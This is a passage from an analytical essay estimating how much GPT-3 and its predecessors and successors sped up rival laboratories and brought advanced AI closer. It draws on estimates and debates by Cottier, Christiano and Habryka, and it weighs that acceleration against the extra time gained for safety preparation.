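Gwern also doubted that the trend would have continued by itself. Each method improves quickly for a while and then levels off, so a steady long-run trend depends on somebody finding new methods. Programs that played Go using an older kind of search had stopped improving before DeepMind combined search with neural networks. On a chart drawn afterwards, DeepMind's program looks like a continuation of the trend, but the trend might have ended without it. The same objection applies to Cottier's compute trends.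 Using them to estimate when a model of GPT-3's scale was due assumes that some laboratory was willing to pay for the next step.

Like Cottier's 11 months, the one-to-two-year figure measures how early GPT-3's performance came. Turning it into a speed-up for rivals requires the same judgement about their plans. If they would otherwise have reached that performance on trend, GPT-3 could have sped them up by as much as two years, but the speed-up should be smaller if Google and DeepMind were about to move faster than the trend anyway.

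The reader who answered Gwern in August 2020 gave a much looser estimate, writing that companies without OpenAI's faith in scale would get to very large models "piecewise, scaling up one paper at a time" and would be a handful of years behind at most. The estimate compares OpenAI's whole approach with its competitors', so it covers more than GPT-3. The reader thought the gap was small, but Gwern thought a few years could decide which company got to advanced AI first.

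Cottier's six months appears to be the latest estimate in months of how much GPT-3 sped up rival laboratories, even though much more had become public about Google's and Microsoft's decisions by 2025 and 2026. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, argue more generally in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that individual developers have little control over which technologies get built. They say the real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to start it, but they do not discuss how long the wait would be. Their argument is compatible with a speed-up of one month or of several years, because an inevitable technology can still arrive much earlier if a particular company pursues it.

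There is no estimate of the speedup from GPT-2 either. Other groups matched its size within six months, but they may already have been close, or they may have hurried because of GPT-2. As with GPT-3, calculating the speedup requires knowing how long they would have taken without it, which nobody has estimated.

Cottier's estimate for GPT-3 also reflects GPT-2's influence. His trends include every language model in Epoch's data up to March 2020, by which time GPT-2 had been public for a year and NVIDIA had already enlarged GPT-2's design. If GPT-2 encouraged companies to train those larger models, it made the trend steeper, so GPT-3 appears less far ahead of it. The six-month estimate therefore covers only the effect GPT-3 added after GPT-2. The combined effect of the two models on Google and DeepMind could be larger.

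## How much earlier did this make advanced AI?

Cottier's central estimate is that Google and DeepMind developed their language models six months sooner, but that did not necessarily bring advanced AI six months closer. When AI able to do most human intellectual work arrives also depends on OpenAI's own progress, the supply of chips and research that does not build on GPT-3. A laboratory can also finish one model six months early and then finish the next on its original schedule.

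### A rough conversion

A simple formula separates the main uncertainties. It is only an illustration, and most of its inputs are assumptions rather than published estimates.

timeline shift = rival speed-up × share of progress due to rivals × share of the gain that lasts

Cottier estimated the first term, the rival speed-up. The second term is the fraction of later progress towards advanced AI that comes from those rivals. If they contribute half of that progress, a six-month gain for them moves the whole field forward by about three months. The third term is the fraction of the field's gain that remains when advanced AI arrives.

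| | Rival speed-up (months) | Share due to rivals | Share that lasts | Timeline shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 months, or under a day |
| Middle | 6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 months |
| High | 18 | 0.75 | 1 | 13.5 months |

The low and high cases use the ends of Cottier's interval for the speed-up. The high case is 540 times the low one, because the speed-up varies by a factor of 18, the lasting share by 10 and the rivals' share by 3. Both cases are unlikely, since each requires all three inputs to be extreme in the same direction. But less extreme inputs still give a range from about a week (3 months × 0.4 × 0.2) to nearly five months (10 months × 0.6 × 0.8).

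The rivals' share of any acceleration is hard to estimate because laboratories learn from each other. Rethink Priorities points out that the leading developer can reach advanced AI sooner by using knowledge that others share. For example, OpenAI could read DeepMind's revised scaling laws of March 2022. If GPT-3 hastened DeepMind's work on large models, it may have hastened that discovery too. The spread of knowledge also affects which developer leads, the size of its lead and the number of competitors, and each of these can change AI timelines.

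The formula also leaves out OpenAI's own progress. If OpenAI had never built GPT-3, its later models would have been delayed as well, and the total shift would be larger. If it had built GPT-3 but kept it secret, most of the shift would come from the effect on rivals.

### Why the gain might fade

A rival that starts early may only reach the limits of chips and money sooner. Suppose, in another invented example, that its largest training run grows sixfold a year. The largest run that chip supply and budgets allow starts out 100 times bigger than the rival's first run, but only doubles each year. The rival then hits the limit after about 4.2 years. With a six-month head start it hits the limit after 3.4 years, but from 4.2 years onwards its runs are no larger than they would have been anyway. Advanced AI therefore arrives six months earlier if it needs 1,000 times the compute of the rival's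 first run, but no earlier if it needs 2,000 times.

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who led OpenAI's team for language model alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and left at the start of 2021, expects gains to fade for another reason. In an October 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he guessed that if the world slowed AI development by a year, faster progress later would make up half of that year, or perhaps two-thirds. There would be more easy discoveries left to make after the slowdown, so researchers would make them faster.

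The same reasoning applies in reverse to a speed-up, because researchers who make the easy discoveries early have fewer left to make later. By Christiano's figures, a third to a half of the gain would last. If rivals sped up by six months and account for half of progress, advanced AI would arrive 1 to 1.5 months earlier. However, his figures were for a slowdown of the whole field in 2023, and a gain made in 2020 has had longer to fade.

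Falling costs also help latecomers. In *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), the programmer Simon Willison estimated that training a model of GPT-2's class cost about $20. The Brown University researchers who copied GPT-2 in August 2019 had estimated $50,000, which is 2,500 times as much. That difference is equivalent to the price halving about every five months. The two estimates are for different training methods, and some of the saving probably came from software that people wrote because GPT-2 and GPT-3 had interested them in language models. Even so, a company that ignored GPT-2 in 2019 did not have to repeat OpenAI's spending to catch up with GPT-2.

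### Why the gain might grow

Chip manufacturers expand when they have customers, so the limit on chips depends partly on orders. Christiano told Patel that NVIDIA probably could not keep increasing production during a pause in AI development, since it depends on the demand. If GPT-3 led companies to order chips earlier, and manufacturers therefore built capacity earlier, more chips would be available sooner and more of the six-month speedup would last.

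Participants in an online debate after ChatGPT's release disagreed about how large such effects are. One thought that releasing a product some months early brings advanced AI forward by at least that many months, because the product attracts money and talent, raises demand for chips and helps with AI research. Another called this a big leap, arguing that nearly all of those things would happen before advanced AI anyway, and that if each happens three months earlier, advanced AI arrives at most three months earlier.

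That reply is right if GPT-3 only made the same events happen sooner. The gain can grow only if the field then progresses faster than it would have at the same stage without GPT-3. Suppose advanced AI was ten years away, and GPT-3 saved six months and also raised the pace of later progress by 10 percent. The remaining nine and a half years of work would take 8.6 years, so advanced AI would arrive 16 months early. The share that lasts would then be about 2.7, compared with the 1 assumed in the high case.

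There is little sign of such a lasting increase at Google, whose largest dense training runs grew no faster after GPT-3 than language model training runs had grown before it. The case for compounding is stronger if GPT-3 gets some credit for ChatGPT, which set off much more investment.

Whether a gain fades or grows also depends on what limits AI progress. In another online discussion, in 2023, a participant compared two deliberately oversimplified worlds. In one, advanced AI arrives as soon as computing becomes cheap enough, so people see early from GPT-3 what is coming, but the date does not change. In the other, advanced AI arrives after the field has worked through a series of ideas, including scaling GPT-2 up to GPT-3. Taking that step early brings the later steps forward, and the publicity draws in people who take the next ones sooner.

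The participant thought the real world was closer to the second and that OpenAI had shortened the time before advanced AI by three to seven years. This was an admittedly unconfident guess at how much later someone else would have built something like ChatGPT if OpenAI had not bet on GPT-3 and on training models with human ratings. The guess is hard to reconcile with Google's progress, since Google had a chatbot before GPT-3 appeared, and another participant thought Google and others were only about six months from their own releases. It also counts a delay to a chatbot as an equal delay to advanced AI, which sets the last two terms of the formula to 1.

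### Christiano and Habryka on ChatGPT

In January 2023, while arguing about ChatGPT, Christiano and Oliver Habryka of LessWrong tried to estimate how many weeks sooner extra investment would bring advanced AI. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano defended his work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they would rate highly. Critics said RLHF had made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous systems. Christiano replied that RLHF had made little difference to profits so far, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well.

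Habryka found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He argued that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and that this had advanced AI capabilities as much as roughly $10 billion of investment would have, on top of whatever GPT-3 had already done.

Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded because it was easy to talk to, and because people had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was. They would have noticed soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. He suggested asking how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long, instead of treating the $10 billion as money that would otherwise never have been invested.

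Christiano also objected that investment in AI depended on OpenAI's existence, Microsoft's willingness to fund it, the Transformer, Google's early decision not to scale up aggressively, PaLM and the way OpenAI released GPT-3. If each of these got as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, he wrote, the total would be far more than 100 percent of the variation in investment.

Habryka answered with a calculation. He guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, including what large companies spend internally. He thought the total might vary by about 50 percent from year to year, and that about half of that variation depended on which products succeeded.

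$200 billion to $500 billion × 0.5 × 0.5 = $50 billion to $125 billion

On these figures, $10 billion is 8 to 20 percent of the variation that products could explain. Habryka thought this share was reasonable for the most successful AI product to date.

Another participant thought the total looked too high. If a big technology company put an extra $50 billion into AI in one year, and spent two dollars on equipment for every dollar on salaries, it would need to hire about 55,000 people. Such companies employed only 100,000 to 200,000 in all. This participant guessed that the major companies would together invest around $50 billion. If the total were smaller, the same $10 billion would be a much bigger share of it and harder to attribute to one product.

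Christiano accepted Habryka's broad definition of investment, under which $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. He guessed that this could bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He said the answer depended on how fast investment was already growing and how quickly returns diminished, but he gave no formula. A crude calculation supports his guess. If progress were proportional to spending, a year with 2 to 5 percent more money would produce an extra 1 to 2.6 weeks of progress, and diminishing returns would reduce that. Allowing for ChatGPT's other effects, Christiano estimated that not releasing it would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks.

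Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He expected more of the money that followed ChatGPT to go directly towards advanced AI, and guessed that each dollar would shorten timelines three to five times as much as an average dollar of AI investment, though he stressed that he was very uncertain about this multiplier. Applying it to Christiano's one to two weeks gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka's estimate was higher still because he thought that ChatGPT might have made the race between companies much worse, and that the extra money would attract more investment.

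Christiano later corrected his objection in Habryka's favour. The variances of independent causes add up to the total variance, but the sizes of their effects can add up to much more than the total standard deviation. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each raise or lower it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Some raise investment and others lower it, so their effects partly cancel out.

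Another participant pointed out that even when causes push in the same direction, their individual effects can add up to more than the total effect. If a company needed both of its founders to exist, each founder is responsible for all of it. In the same way, GPT-3 and some Google manager's decision to fund PaLM could each be responsible for the whole six months that Google gained, so adding their effects would count the same six months twice.

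### What the exchange implies for GPT-3

Habryka thought that GPT-3 had affected investment more than ChatGPT did, and that both were much more important than GPT-3.5, the improved model that came between them. If a dollar of investment had the same effect in both periods, his view implies that GPT-3 shifted AI timelines by more than 8 to 16 weeks.

A shift of 8 to 16 weeks is large compared with the middle case of 0.9 months. If GPT-3 sped up rivals by six months and rivals account for half of progress, that shift requires 60% to 120% of the gain to last. Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks, if it also applied to GPT-3, would require only 8% to 31%. So two people could agree on how much GPT-3 sped up Google and still disagree severalfold about how much earlier it made advanced AI.

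Habryka's ranking fits the funding figures only if Microsoft's $10 billion deal counts as an effect of GPT-3. His multiplier also applies less well to GPT-3 than to ChatGPT. He based it on money going directly towards advanced AI after ChatGPT, while much of the money start-ups raised after GPT-3 was for writing tools and other applications.

Christiano thought the best argument that safety researchers had done harm was about their role in training language models, more than about RLHF. He recalled that Geoffrey Irving, who later worked on DeepMind's Gopher, started a larger team at OpenAI in 2018 to fine-tune language models with human feedback. The team had to build a lot of infrastructure for scaling and working with them while colleagues were developing GPT-2. Several of the people who built GPT-3 also cared about safety and went on to found Anthropic.

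Their involvement made the models appear earlier only if OpenAI would have struggled to replace them. Few people in 2019 had both the skill and the conviction to train models of this size, so losing even a handful of them could have delayed OpenAI by months.

### Looking back from inside OpenAI

Christiano also estimated his own effect in a footnote he added long after the original post. His wild guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten. He thought he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures agree if the whole gain lasts, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days.

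Christiano wrote the footnote partly to answer people who thought he had done serious damage, so he had a reason to prefer a small number. He was also estimating one person's contribution, not a model's effect. Dozens of people built GPT-3, and its effect must be larger than his, but multiplying his estimate of a few days by the size of the team would not measure it, because the team members depended on each other.

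Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI when it trained GPT-2 and later moved to Anthropic, published a retrospective in 2024 on the decision to withhold the full model. Willison quotes Clark's comparison with financial trading, where people can be right about what will happen but wrong about when, and lose their money waiting. Clark was writing about forecasts of misuse, but the warning applies equally to AI timelines. People who foresaw in 2019 that scaling would work could still have been wrong by years about when rivals would act on it.

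### Did earlier models buy time to prepare?

Some people think it was worth bringing advanced AI slightly closer because GPT-3 and its successors also gave the world earlier warning. On this view, the important quantity is

preparation time = date of advanced AI − date when useful preparation begins

If GPT-3 made useful preparation start six months earlier and advanced AI arrive 0.9 months earlier, it added 5.1 months of preparation time. It added no preparation time if both came earlier by the same amount.

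Christiano made part of this argument about ChatGPT when he told Patel that the world was preparing much faster than before its release. He was glad that governments were already discussing AI policy. Without ChatGPT, people might not have started paying attention to AI until GPT-4 or the model after it, and each delay would have left less time before AI became dangerous. He still thought the publicity had probably done more harm than good, but much less harm than speeding up AI as a whole.

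He had also argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that holding back spending makes later progress more abrupt. If companies spend little for years and then realise what they could build, they can scale up very quickly. He would rather the first systems that transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a company already spending $10 billion has less room to increase its spending suddenly.

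Safety researchers may also have benefited from getting large language models earlier. A participant in the 2023 discussion argued that most alignment research done before these models would have produced nothing useful, because it assumed that advanced AI would behave more like a conventional computer program. If so, a few more years without the models would have helped researchers little.

The benefits of a release may have been coming anyway. Language models are useful enough to attract money and researchers, who then work on more advanced AI. If advanced AI therefore tends to follow language models after a fairly regular interval, building the models earlier shifts the period for preparation without lengthening it. One participant thought this the most likely of several possibilities. In that case, the public would have become alarmed later without OpenAI, but at about the same stage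 of AI's development.

GPT-3 itself seems to have prompted little preparation. Christiano thought that a ten-year pause in AI development would have been much more useful in 2023 than in 2021, when GPT-3 had been public for a year but governments had fewer plans to carry out. GPT-3 also disappointed him as a research tool. He had expected methods in which AI systems debate each other, or break hard questions into parts, to start working on Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, but he later concluded that he had underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100.

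Some preparation is useful however fast AI advances. A contributor to *GPT2, Five Years On*, an online discussion of Clark's essay, argued that many disputes about AI policy stem from different assumptions about how quickly particular abilities will improve, so more people, including some with links to governments, should track those abilities. From 2020, they could test GPT-3 if they had access to it.

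The harm from a shorter timeline also depends on which weeks are lost. Christiano points out in a footnote that people did little to reduce the risks of AI in a typical week of 2018, so a moment like ChatGPT's release coming a week sooner is not a great loss. This argument holds only if the public reaction comes sooner along with advanced AI. If advanced AI comes sooner but the reaction does not, the lost weeks are later ones, when many more people are working on the problem. Since ChatGPT descended from GPT-3, GPT-3 probably brought both closer, and much of the lost time was probably time when few people would have been preparing.
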